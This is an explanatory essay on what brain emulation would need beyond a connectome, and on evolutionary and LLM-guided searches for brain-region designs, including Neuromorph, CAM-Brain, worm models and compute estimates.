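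Labels might show which synapses have the molecular machinery for a particular rule, but researchers would first have to discover in living tissue what that machinery does. If all synapses of a given type follow the same rule, they would have to do this only once per type, which is much easier than measuring every synapse. On the scale Zanichelli and colleagues use to rank brain models, plasticity ranges from none, through short-term changes, to the growth and removal of whole connections, so a model at the top of the scale has to change its own connectome.

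The brain's current state includes the voltage of every neuron, the concentrations of chemicals around it, and any pattern of firing that is holding information in mind. Leaving this out would erase whatever the animal was doing or thinking, and fixing the tissue destroys the electrical part. The loss is probably limited, because surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient can later wake with long-term memories intact. Those memories must therefore depend on something more durable than ongoing firing. The model would still need a starting state from which normal activity can develop, as Izhikevich and Edelman found when their simulated cortex kept falling silent.

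### Hormones, the body and development

Hormones carry signals between the brain and the rest of the body, and affect hunger, sleep, stress and sexual behaviour. The worm's peptides and hormones can act over long distances, so its connectome cannot fully represent them. Without such signals, the fly feeding model never gets full. A preserved brain may contain receptors for a hormone, but not the gut, fat or glands that release it. A modeller would have to simulate those organs or supply realistic hormone levels, and the levels would have to respond to what the model does, so that eating stops its hunger.

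Whether the software must include development depends on how researchers build the brain. They can skip it if they scan an adult brain, because the scan already contains the result. Generating a brain from genes or growth rules requires all of it, including the experiences that guide it. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella gives several examples: the visual cortex develops properly only if it receives visual signals, seeing depth with two eyes requires using both of them, and the language areas require exposure to language. A model built by the right growth rules but given no visual input would develop abnormal vision, as an animal would.

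### Learning algorithms, drives and training signals

The components described so far would let a simulated brain run and change, but they would not explain why it changes in useful directions. In the rule above, something has to compute m, the signal that an outcome was good.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives one account of where that signal comes from. More than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, belongs to what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem. It "learns from scratch", meaning it starts with nothing useful stored in it, like an empty memory or a neural network with random weights. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which does not learn from scratch. According to neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the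 Steering Subsystem is mostly hardwired and sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape what the Learning Subsystem learns.

In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns from scratch, but genes still supply its learning algorithm and the rough connections between regions. They also provide signals from below the cortex that direct its attention to things such as the sound of human speech. A simulated cortex without a steering system would therefore resemble a learning program with nothing to learn. This fits the large cortical simulations, which had plausible activity and sometimes plasticity but no goals.

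Marblestone puts more emphasis on the variety of these signals. In machine learning, a cost function or loss function is a score that training tries to reduce, and programmers often use a fairly simple one, such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specific ones, which might train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs in its way of life. In December 2025 Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these functions may also switch on at different stages of development, giving the brain a kind of curriculum. One way to write this is

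L(t) = Σₖ αₖ(t) Lₖ

where each Lₖ is a separate objective, such as attending to faces or keeping one's balance, and αₖ(t) is its importance at age t. In a real brain, each objective might train only one region. To copy this, a modeller would have to find the objectives and the timetable as well as the learning algorithm.

The two views are compatible, since a steering system could generate many training signals, but both are still hypotheses. When Patel asked whether the cortex has one universal learning algorithm, Marblestone said nobody knows. If different regions use very different algorithms, the learning part of the software will be larger than Byrnes expects.

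Byrnes also thinks the steering part will be harder to understand. The cortex's job is to predict what will happen and choose actions that bring rewards, so each of its methods should be explainable by how it helps with that. An instinct may have no such explanation, and Byrnes imagines one that follows no simple rule but survived because it helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others. A scan could in principle record the circuit for such an instinct, but the brainstem and hypothalamus rely heavily on neuropeptides, so the wiring alone is likely to be least informative in the regions that set goals.

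### Could most of these details be unnecessary?

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that surprisingly few biological details affect which algorithms a brain learns. They distinguish details that *constrain* the algorithm from details that merely *serve* it. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon serves the program, since the chip can't work without it, but it doesn't restrict which programs can run. Limited memory is a constraint because it rules out some programs.

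Two main examples of constraints on neurons are that they can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, such as an object's height and its brightness. Without constraints, each neuron could carry any mixture of the two. If firing can't be negative and the brain has to keep total firing low, the arrangement that uses the least energy often gives each neuron one quantity. This could explain why many real neurons respond to a single recognisable thing. Artificial networks trained to track their own position have also developed the mechanism that biologists found in the fly's head-direction system, even though the networks have no ion channels, glia or realistic synapses.

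When pressed, Whittington and Dorrell list ion channels, dendrites, glia, spiking and plasticity rules among the details that probably play a smaller part. They think neuromodulators shape how the brain carries out an algorithm, but not which algorithm it uses. They mention exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the exact timing of their pulses, and call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples come from navigation and memory, where researchers have a good idea of what the brain is computing.

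Wiring alone can also do a lot. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) tested a model based only on the fly's connectome. The model could tell which colour of dot was more numerous, although its training had not included the number of dots. Random networks with the same total wiring length and the same mix of long and short connections came close but were always slightly worse.

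These results are more useful for borrowing the brain's methods than for emulating a brain. A fly's wiring may suit a model that counts dots even if the model doesn't use the wiring as a fly would. Details that only serve the algorithm can also be essential to a copy, just as a copy of a chip's circuits wouldn't work without the chemical treatment of the silicon. A modeller can replace such a detail with something simpler, but only after learning what it does.

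### How large is the software?

Kurzweil has long argued that the brain's design must be fairly small because it comes from the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, which Kurzweil rounds to 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so a computer could compress it to about 50 million bytes. If half of that concerns the brain, the design is 25 million bytes, which Kurzweil equates to a million lines of code.

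Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* contains an earlier version of this argument, in which Kurzweil used a figure of 23 million bytes. He also addressed the objection that the genome is too small to describe the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, which he estimated would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. A rough calculation supports this estimate. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a plain list of 100 trillion connections would need about 460 terabytes, or nearly 600,000 times the uncompressed genome. Kurzweil argued that genes specify processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves, rather than listing the connections.

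The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010). Myers wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for using them, not a design. The brain emerges as billions of cells interact with each other and their surroundings, so, in Myers's words, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long. Biologists can't work out what it does from its sequence alone, because that depends on how it interacts with other proteins, which people had to discover by experiment. Myers also complained that nobody at the time could predict how a protein folds from its sequence. Software can now do this for most proteins, but predicting everything a protein does in a developing brain is a much bigger problem.

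Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome only as evidence of how complex the brain is, not as a method of building one. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that a seed's size does not limit the complexity of what grows from it if the process keeps adding information. For instance, one cannot tell how much software people will write for a processor by counting its transistors.

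Both arguments are partly right, and it helps to write down everything that goes into a brain:

B ≤ G + D + E + R

B is the length of the shortest complete description of a particular brain. The other terms are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of its genome (G); the rules of development, including the chemistry and the contents of the egg (D); the signals it receives from its environment (E); and the chance events that affect its growth (R). Kurzweil's 25 million bytes is an estimate of part of G. Myers's processor analogy is about E, because people add software to a processor from outside, as experience adds information to a brain. The analogy therefore does not show that the starting design is large.

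For a generic brain, R hardly matters, since any typical set of random events will produce a working brain. Generic experience will do for E, though Novella argues that E can't be left out, because a developing brain interacts with its environment from the start. That leaves D, which Kurzweil's figure omits. The laws of chemistry may have a short description, but nobody has a program that can apply them to a growing brain, and running one might take an enormous amount of computing.

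Kurzweil's argument shows that evolution didn't have to specify each synapse, and that learning algorithms and innate drives must fit into a modest number of genes. But Myers is right that a modeller can't use those genes as a blueprint without simulating development. A modeller who skips development and describes the finished parts directly may need far more than 25 million bytes. Even a description of 25 million bytes can be very hard to find, because there are 2^200,000,000 different files of that length.

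### A generic brain and a copy of one person

The genome argument applies only to a generic brain, one that could see, learn and want things as a typical member of its species does. A particular adult's synapses also reflect decades of experience and chance, so the terms E and R must again be counted in full. Myers made this point about Kurzweil himself, arguing that a uniform array of identical cortical modules might not even give a working generic brain and certainly wouldn't reproduce Kurzweil's.

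Kurzweil (2000) described scanning one person's brain and recreating it in a computer by 2035 from a copy of its connections and neurotransmitter concentrations. The programmers would have to understand the brain's local processes but not necessarily how the whole brain works. Judging by the inventory, his list of what to copy seems too short, since it mentions neither ion channels nor plasticity rules.

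| Component | Generic working brain | Copy of one person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synaptic strengths | Typical values, which learning can refine | That person's values |
| Ion channels | Typical values that work together | Close enough to preserve the person's own balance |
| Neuromodulators and hormones | Typical receptors and levels | The same, plus lasting individual differences |
| Plasticity rules | Essential | Probably the same generic rules |
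| Current electrical activity | Any healthy starting state | Probably replaceable |
| Innate drives | Typical of the species | Typical, with personal variations |
| Memories | None, if it can learn | Essential |

Emulating a generic brain is easier in some respects than copying a particular person, and harder in others. A generic brain can start without memories, but it needs working plasticity and drives to acquire any. Without plasticity, a copy of a person could still remember a childhood and hold a short conversation, but it couldn't form new long-term memories.

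The main uncertainty about copying an individual is where the brain stores memories. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes a proposal that large synapses are the physical traces of long-term memories, since they survive longer than small ones. If so, a scan that measured synapse size would capture much of what a person knew. But synapses change size spontaneously, so it is hard to see how any one of them could hold a memory for decades. Some researchers now think the brain stores memories in the pattern of connections across a network.

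Such a pattern would make copying easier because random errors would largely cancel. If a memory depends on the combined strength of 1,000 similar synapses, and a scan misjudges each by a random 20%, the total is off by only about 0.6%. But if the software made a systematic error, such as assigning the wrong transmitter to every Kenyon cell in a fly, the errors would not cancel. The model might get the sign or timing of thousands of synapses wrong at once, and sharper images of each synapse would not fix it.

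Personality may be harder to copy than memory. In the comments on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes doubted that a scan of every neuron and synapse would produce someone who felt the same and kept the same inclinations, suspecting that too many circuits, especially in the brainstem, depend on glia or on graded signals that such a scan would miss. The peptide map gives this guess some support. A copy could have all of a person's memories and still react to hunger, danger or other people in ways the person's friends would not recognise.

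## How would an evolutionary search over brain-region designs work, and what has been tried?

Modellers could also try to supply the missing software without measuring it. An evolutionary search generates many variants of a design, scores them, keeps the best, alters those and repeats the process. Modellers can use it without knowing how to make a good design, as long as they can recognise one.

Engineers have already used evolutionary search to design an antenna for NASA's ST5 mission, simulating how well each candidate shape would perform. A pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair designed by a contractor, and the evolved design took about three person-months of work instead of five. The method is harder to apply to a brain region, which lacks an antenna's well-understood physics and single-number measure of performance.

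### The procedure

The thing that evolves is a brain-region design, a candidate specification of one region's cell types, connection rules, parameters and learning rules. The search has six steps:

1. **Encode.** Write the design as a list of numbers or a short program. It might include the share of inhibitory neurons, the density of each ion channel, and the learning rate in a plasticity rule.
2. **Grow.** Generate a network from the design. If a connectome exists, the modellers can fix the wiring and encode only what the map leaves out.
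3. **Run.** Give the network inputs, for long enough to let it learn if it has a learning rule.
4. **Score.** Apply the fitness function, which turns the network's performance into a number.
5. **Select.** Keep the designs with the best scores.
6. **Vary.** Copy the survivors with random changes (mutation) or combine parts of two of them (crossover), then return to step 2.

A design can be much shorter than a description of the network it produces. Suppose a region has a million neurons of 20 types, and each neuron receives 1,000 synapses, for a total of a billion. A rule that gives one connection probability and one average strength for each ordered pair of types needs only 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 numbers. The search adjusts those 800 numbers, and a learning rule adjusts the individual synapses while the network runs. The next generation inherits the design but not what the network learned.

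The selection step can favour a candidate that was lucky rather than better. If 100,000 candidates are equally good, but chance events in each run shift their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score will typically be about 22 points above the average. Modellers therefore have to test the leading candidates again, which takes more computation.

### Kokotajlo's Neuromorph

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sketched a search of this kind for the whole human brain and called it Neuromorph. It was one of five answers to a thought experiment about what people could have built by the end of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. In that world, the largest AI projects would have had about 10^35 FLOP (arithmetic operations) available.

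The project would start by scanning someone's brain and building a simulation that matched the scan as closely as possible. It would choose random values, within biologically plausible limits, for everything the scan missed. The simulated brain, with the relevant parts of a body, would then run in a virtual environment for a simulated year. Kokotajlo expected the first attempts to produce gibberish, but pointed out that children also start with largely random connections and learn.

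The search would then vary the simulation's parameters, the rules by which neurons change, and the starting conditions. It could also vary any connections the scan had left uncertain. Kokotajlo's budget allowed for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, each running for a year. Kokotajlo thought the space of possibilities could not be too large, because the human genome has little room for complicated instructions.

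The goal of Neuromorph is a generic working brain, perhaps not even a very human one, rather than a copy of a particular person. Kokotajlo said in replies to readers that it would be extremely surprising if the result were recognisably the person whose brain was scanned. Selection would recreate some of the brain's tricks and produce workarounds for others.

Neuromorph needs less compute than evolving minds from scratch because it starts from the brain's scanned anatomy. Crystal Nights, another of the five answers, would use no scan and would evolve minds from primitive creatures in a planet-sized virtual world. Kokotajlo cited an estimate by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that repeating evolution this way would take about 10^41 FLOP, a million times the budget.

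The proposal doesn't specify a fitness function, though what the search finds depends on it. At first Kokotajlo wrote only that the search might eventually find "something intelligent", and later described success as competence at the sort of tasks used to train game-playing programs and language models.

### Three ways to score a candidate

A search could reward a candidate for matching recordings from a real brain. For a piece of visual cortex, modellers would show the model and a mouse the same videos and correlate the simulated activity with the recorded activity. The great advantage is that they can score one region by itself, using recorded signals as its input. But they need recordings from living tissue, which for most of the human brain means scans that average over huge numbers of neurons. Degeneracy is also a problem, as it was with the pyloric circuits, because candidates with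 the wrong design can still match the recordings. Scoring candidates on how they respond when neurons are silenced would eliminate many of these.

Scoring a design by the behaviour it produces in a body requires no neural recordings, because a camera can record how an animal walks or feeds. But the score depends on how the brain, body and surroundings interact, so a bad score doesn't reveal which brain region is at fault. A good score can also mislead, as when a worm brain made a fly's body walk.

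Task performance is the easiest criterion to measure. The modellers might score a candidate on recognising objects or finding its way through a maze, but such a score doesn't favour biological realism. A simulated visual cortex selected for sorting photographs could evolve into an ordinary image classifier that keeps only some of its original anatomy. Lappalainen and colleagues got neurons that behaved realistically by training their model on a task, but the connectome had already fixed most of that model.

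| Fitness function | Can it score one region alone? | Main data needed | What could score well for the wrong reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match to recordings | Yes, with recorded inputs | Activity of living neurons | A different mechanism with the same activity |
| Behaviour in a body | Rarely | Movements, and a realistic body | A controller unlike the animal's |
| Task performance | Only if the region has a known task | Examples of the task | Any program that solves the task |

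A plain average of the scores hides differences between candidates. A candidate that scores 0.9 on the task and 0.3 on recordings has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on both, although the first may be a good classifier and a poor model of the brain. A multi-objective search avoids this by keeping every candidate that no other beats on every measure.

### Searching one region at a time

Neuromorph varies a whole brain at once. Dividing the brain into regions could make the search far smaller. With 50 regions and ten candidate designs for each, trying every combination would mean testing 10^50 brains. If the modellers could score each region alone, they would need only 50 × 10 = 500 tests, and could then combine the best design for each region.

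This works if the quality of the whole brain is a sum of separate contributions:

F = f₁(d₁) + f₂(d₂) + … + f₅₀(d₅₀)

where dᵣ is the design chosen for region r and fᵣ is how much that design contributes. The best choice for one region is then the same whatever the others are doing. But regions exchange signals, so a more realistic formula has extra terms for pairs of regions:

F = Σᵣ fᵣ(dᵣ) + Σᵣ,ₛ gᵣₛ(dᵣ, dₛ)

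If the g terms are large, the best design for one region depends on the designs of its neighbours.

A search that combines regions from different working designs can produce a design that fails. The two-neuron circuit described earlier shows how, with each neuron now standing for a region. A pair with weights of 0.1 and 2.5 works, and its activity dies away at a rate of −0.5. So does a pair with weights of 2.5 and 0.1. If the search combines the strong halves of the two pairs, both weights are 2.5, the growth rate is +1.5, and activity runs away. If it combines the weak halves, both weights are 0.1, the rate is −0.9, and signals fade almost twice as fast as they should.

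Testing a region alone also requires supplying its inputs. Modellers can replay recorded inputs, but in a complete brain a region's output affects what it receives a moment later. A slightly wrong design may therefore look fine with replayed inputs but drift once it is connected to the rest of the brain. Even if each of 50 separately chosen designs independently had a 95% chance of working with the others, the chance that all 50 would work together would be only 0.95^50, or about 8%.

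Some search strategies need between 500 and 10^50 tests. If the regions fell into ten groups of five, with strong interactions only inside each group, the modellers could search each group jointly and test 10 × 10^5 = 1,000,000 combinations. In cooperative coevolution, each region has its own evolving population of designs, and the search scores each candidate by testing it in a brain made from representatives of the other populations. The modellers could also choose designs for the regions in stages, keeping earlier choices fixed while they search for the next.

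The success of an evolutionary search depends less on the number of possible combinations than on whether the score shows partial progress. Suppose each of 50 regions has ten candidate designs, one of which is right, and the whole brain's score equals the number of regions that are right. Changing one region at a time would find the answer in at most 451 whole-brain tests. But if the score stays at zero until all 50 are right, nothing guides the search, and it would need about 5 × 10^49 tests on average. Real brains are presumably somewhere in between, since people and animals can lose the use of one region and keep many of their abilities.

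These counts hold only if the right design is among the ten candidates. If a region depends on a kind of plasticity that none of them includes, searching the same ten for longer will not find the right design.

### How much computing would it take?

The cost of a search is the number of trials multiplied by the length of each trial and the computing rate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worked out an example for the worm in reply to Kokotajlo. It uses Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2 million FLOP/s for a detailed model of one neuron:

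302 neurons × 1.2 million FLOP/s × 86,400 s × 10,000 trials ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

This much computation would be enough to run 100 generations of 100 worms, each for one simulated day. Shah put the price at about $3 in 2021. A chip performing 10^15 FLOP/s would finish in about five minutes. The same search with the male fly's 166,700 neurons would take about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or two days on that chip.

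The computing rate for a human brain is uncertain. Cotra used 10^15 FLOP/s, while 86 billion neurons at 1.2 million FLOP/s each come to about 10^17 FLOP/s.

| Search | FLOP/s per brain | Length of a trial | Trials | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | 3.6 × 10^8 | One day | 10,000 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Fly | 2 × 10^11 | One day | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| Human, low estimate | 10^15 | One year | 10,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
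| Human, high estimate | 10^17 | One year | 10,000 | 3 × 10^28 |
| Neuromorph in full | 10^17 | One year | 10 billion | 3 × 10^34 |

Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took around 5 × 10^26. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so the largest runs of 2026 probably exceed 10^27 FLOP. The low estimate for 10,000 human-brain trials is therefore within the range of a present-day training run. The high estimate is about 60 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and Kokotajlo's full search would take about 60 million times as much as Grok 4.

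Testing the regions separately would take far less computing than testing every combination of designs in a whole brain. If each of the 50 regions used a fiftieth of the brain's computing, 500 separate one-year trials, ten per region, would use as much as ten one-year trials of a whole brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole brain, that is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3 took. Testing all 10^50 combinations would take 3 × 10^72 FLOP.

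The totals count only arithmetic, and large neural simulations also spend a lot of time moving data between processors. The totals also don't show how long the search would take. Computers can run the 100 brains of one generation at the same time, but they must score those brains before starting the next generation. If each brain runs for a simulated year, 100 generations take a century at normal speed. Finishing in a year would mean running every brain 100 times faster than real time, so 100 brains at the low estimate would need 10^19 FLOP/s. Kokotajlo's 100,000 generations would need to run 100,000 times faster than real time to finish in a year.

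Modellers could save a lot of computing time by stopping hopeless candidates early. A network that falls silent in its first second, as Izhikevich and Edelman's did, doesn't need a year of testing. But stopping early risks discarding a design that learns slowly at first and might be better in the end.

### CAM-Brain, a project to evolve an artificial brain

The most ambitious attempt to build a brain by evolutionary search was probably CAM-Brain, which Hugo de Garis led at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto. Its goal, set in 1993, was an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis argued that such a brain could be evolved even though it would be too complex for people to design, because a system's complexity doesn't matter to evolution as long as its fitness scores keep rising. He had already evolved small networks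 that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, peck at food and mate, and he reported that nearly every network he tried to evolve had worked.

CAM-Brain evolved modules, small networks that each grew inside a cube of 13,824 cells, and did not copy any animal's anatomy. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes the process. Each cell held a six-bit growth instruction, such as "grow straight" or "turn left", and the cube's instructions made up the module's "chromosome" of about 91,000 bits. Neurons sent out growth signals, and blank cells that received them became pieces of axon or dendrite. Once the network had grown, the program fed it pulses, compared its output with a target, and bred the best modules. A run had 30 to 100 modules per generation and lasted 200 to 600 generations, for up to 60,000 tests.

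This was slow on the group's existing computer, a specialised machine from MIT. One module took up to 69 minutes, so a brain of 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. The group therefore commissioned the CAM-Brain Machine, built from 72 reprogrammable chips, which could update up to 152 billion cells a second. De Garis and colleagues said it would evolve a module in about a second, though by their own figures a run of the maximum length would take at least five seconds. The machine could then run up to 32,768 finished modules together, with nearly 38 million neurons, fast enough to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko.

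The published modules, which the group evolved in software before the machine arrived, were simple but worked. One computed "exclusive or", firing when exactly one of its two inputs was active. It scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations, and signal delays made a perfect score impossible. Another stayed silent for 30 time steps, fired for 20 and then went silent again, with no errors. De Garis and colleagues suggested that such long chromosomes evolved quickly because so many different circuits could do the job, in which case degeneracy helped the search.

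They were proudest of a motion detector, which they compared to neurons in a cat's visual cortex. Its input was a grid of 12 by 12 neurons. In one test the rows fired in turn, like a line of light moving down the grid, and in the other, 12 random neurons fired at each step. Over 90 steps the best module fired 35 more times for the line than for the random pattern. The search optimised this difference, but a module could score well without detecting motion, by responding to any complete row, moving or still. A line moving upwards would have been a better comparison than the random pattern.

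People still had to do the hardest part of the design, which was choosing each module's function, writing its test, and deciding which modules to connect. CAM-Brain could use small, separate searches, as in the decomposition example, because humans had specified what every part was for. Nobody has such a specification for the regions of a real brain. De Garis and colleagues expected human creativity to become the bottleneck once the machine was running. In Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge* (1999), de Garis described an enlarged plan for 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons, and said the challenge for the following year was to create an architecture for the brain.

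Testing thousands of movement modules on the real robot kitten would have been too slow, so the group planned to use a simulated one. The simulation would still limit how fast the search could run, and the group admitted that this gave up some of the speed they had built special hardware to get.

*The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reproduces de Garis's account of how the project ended. De Garis had moved to Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels that bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. At first the machine was poorly cooled and often cut off the building's power. It worked well in a new building, but Starlab had not paid the machine's supplier in full, and the supplier switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month, and wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

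Funding problems ended the project before it could test its main idea, so its failure is little evidence about whether tens of thousands of evolved modules could work together. The project did show that evolving one small module with a clear target is fairly easy. In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, de Garis said that people still had no idea how the brain works, and that real AI would probably have to wait for brain scanning, which is where Neuromorph starts.

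### Evolving the worm's missing values

Searches on the worm start with its real wiring. In 2005, Suzuki and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary search, to set the connection weights and firing thresholds. Kaufman reports that the resulting software showed various wormlike behaviours. In a related conference paper, *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans*, Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake connected a simulated body with muscles to a circuit for responding to gentle touch. OpenWorm planned a similar search, Bionet, to compute the connection strengths that would produce the worm's responses to sensory input.

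These projects scored their models on behaviour, which many different circuits can produce. Another group designed its method around this problem. They searched the connectome for the smallest circuit linking the worm's chemical sensors to the motor neurons in its neck, then evolved the unknown electrical properties until the model steered along a chemical gradient as well as a worm does. They repeated the search many times and compared how the successful circuits worked. A single winner would have hidden the remaining uncertainty. When equally good circuits use different mechanisms, the behaviour alone can't show which one the worm uses, but experimenters can look for those differences in real worms.

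Other researchers have used a genetic algorithm to infer the sign of each synapse in a worm's seven-neuron crawling circuit, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. They looked for the signs that best reproduced the share of time worms spend moving forwards and backwards. A sign has only two values, so this search is much smaller than one over synaptic strengths, but its result still depends on how well the rest of the model represents the worm.

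A search that doesn't start from an animal's wiring can produce a network very unlike the animal's. In *A reverse-engineering approach to building our understanding of nervous systems*, Thevenon (2014) evolved networks of up to 30 neurons, with seven on-off sensors and three outputs, and scored them by how long they survived in a virtual environment. There were about 10^43 possible networks. The network that survived longest used 27 neurons and two of the outputs, and had a variety of reflexes. Only four of its 160 connections were inhibitory. Thevenon had taken the worm as a reference, but the score did not reward resemblance to one. The result is therefore evidence that evolution can find simple reflexes in a large search space, but not that it can reconstruct a worm.

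These searches are small versions of what Kokotajlo proposed, though Kokotajlo said he did not know whether anyone had tried Neuromorph on the worm. None of the searches included a full nervous system that learns. A search for one would need a plasticity rule in each design and a test of learning in the score.

### From ion channels to whole brains

Evolutionary search has been used for longer on single neurons. The modeller takes a cell's shape as known and evolves the densities of its ion channels, scoring each candidate by how closely its voltage matches a recording from the real cell. Shahrzad, Gajawelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution With Purpose*, trace this work to the fitting of single-neuron conductances in the 2000s. In 2006 Achard and De Schutter applied evolutionary search to a detailed model of the Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, and found that a broad,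 connected range of settings worked. In 2007 a group that included Markram used multi-objective search to match several features of a cell's electrical activity at once.

These models supply ion-channel values that a connectome lacks. They are also easy to score because an experimenter can inject a known current into one cell and record its response. But each result requires a recording from a living cell, and a model that matches an isolated neuron may not behave correctly in a network, as the five pyloric circuits with identical synapses showed.

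Shahrzad and colleagues, from Cognizant, Stanford and the University of Texas, worked at a much larger scale, modelling the brains of 100 people from the Human Connectome Project. They divided each person's cortex into 400 areas and represented each area with a pair of equations for the average activity of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They took the strengths of the long-range connections from a brain scan. They then searched for parameters that would reproduce each person's functional connectivity, the table of correlations in activity between every pair of areas while the person rests in a scanner.

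In the simplest version, all 400 areas shared 20 parameters. In the other versions, each of seven large networks of areas, such as those for vision and attention, had its own 20, for a total of 140. Each parameter had 1,000 possible values, which gave 10^60 possible combinations with 20 parameters and 10^420 with 140. Each search ran for 120 generations of 100 candidates. The best 20 passed unchanged to the next generation, so the search tested fewer than 10,000 combinations per person.

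Using 140 parameters gave a much better fit. Shahrzad and colleagues then averaged the parameters fitted to 99 people and tested them on the hundredth. The averaged model became unstable and scored zero when the search had adjusted all 140 parameters at once, but it still worked when the search had started with values shared by the whole brain and then let one or two networks at a time take their own values.

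They describe the failure as overfitting, which means capturing quirks of one dataset that don't carry over to others. This may be right, but the test also has the averaging problem described earlier, which can arise without overfitting. The 20-parameter version also failed, so too many parameters can't be the whole explanation. Testing each person's model on a second scan of the same person would help separate the two possibilities.

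A further test compared people's evolved parameters with their scores on a reasoning test and on two scales of emotional and behavioural problems. The parameters were reliably related to the scores only when the staged search released the networks in an order based on the hierarchy of the cortex, from areas that combine many kinds of information to those tied to the senses and movement. Parameters from a search with randomly ordered stages also held up when averaged, but they didn't predict the scores. So it seems that staging kept the models stable and that using biological knowledge to order the stages made the parameters informative.

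This is the closest anyone has come to evolving separate parameters for the brain's regions, and it is encouraging for the idea of settling regions in stages. But the parameters are settings in a coarse model of resting activity, not designs for tissue. They differ between people in a way that is statistically related to how those people did on a reasoning test, but the model itself can't take the test.

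### Gradient training as an alternative

Most AI systems learn by gradient descent. A program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. The calculation works backwards through the network. For a large language model, a forward and a backward pass together take about three times as much computation as a forward pass.

An evolutionary search gets much less information from each trial than gradient-based training does. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system has 734 unknown parameters. Finding the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take 735 runs of the model, while a backward pass finds it with about as much computation as three runs. Testing a random mutation takes fewer runs, but the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/27 of the steepest slope, and that fraction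 shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters. The efficiency of gradients is why Lappalainen and colleagues could fit their model, and why large language models are usually trained with gradients rather than by mutating their weights.

Kokotajlo wrote that Neuromorph would use stochastic gradient descent, although its generations of competing brains amount to an evolutionary search. The difference matters because gradients don't always exist. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change in a synapse usually makes no difference and occasionally makes a sudden one. Modellers can train spiking networks by treating the jump as a smooth slope, but there is no slope between 20 cell types and 21. Long simulations are also a problem. One extra pulse completely changed Izhikevich and Edelman's model within half a second, and a gradient calculated over a simulated year would be useless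 in a system that sensitive.

Evolution can compare different kinds of design, while gradients can tune the many continuous values within each one. A combined search might evolve the list of cell types and the form of a plasticity rule, then use gradients to fit the connection strengths before scoring each design. The score would then better reflect how well the design can perform, because it would depend less on the initial settings.

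### Language models that write the candidates

Random mutation is also wasteful because most changes to a working program break it. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model write the new candidates instead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem of finding the largest collection of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. The language model wrote a function that ranked the points, and an ordinary program used the ranking to build a collection. Functions that led to larger collections went back into the prompt as examples for the next round.

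The original FunSearch could not fit a candidate's numerical parameters. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) describes an extended version that fits them. It can estimate parameters with a neural network trained on simulations, a method similar to the one used on the pyloric circuit, so it also works on models without gradients. In 2025, two other systems, CogFunSearch and GeCCo, used language models to write models of how people or animals behave.

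Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, took this further with a system called DisCo. Each candidate was a short program that predicted a person's next choice in one of three experiments, which involved planning, learning which of three options gave the most reward, and recognising words seen earlier. An ordinary gradient method fitted the program's parameters to the first half of each person's choices, and the search scored the program on the second half, with a penalty for extra parameters. After 200 candidates, Kwon and colleagues tested the highest-scoring program on people the search had not used.

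| Experiment | Standard model's score | Average score of evolved models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 255 | 221 |
| Learning | 76 | 74 |
| Memory | 62 | 56 |

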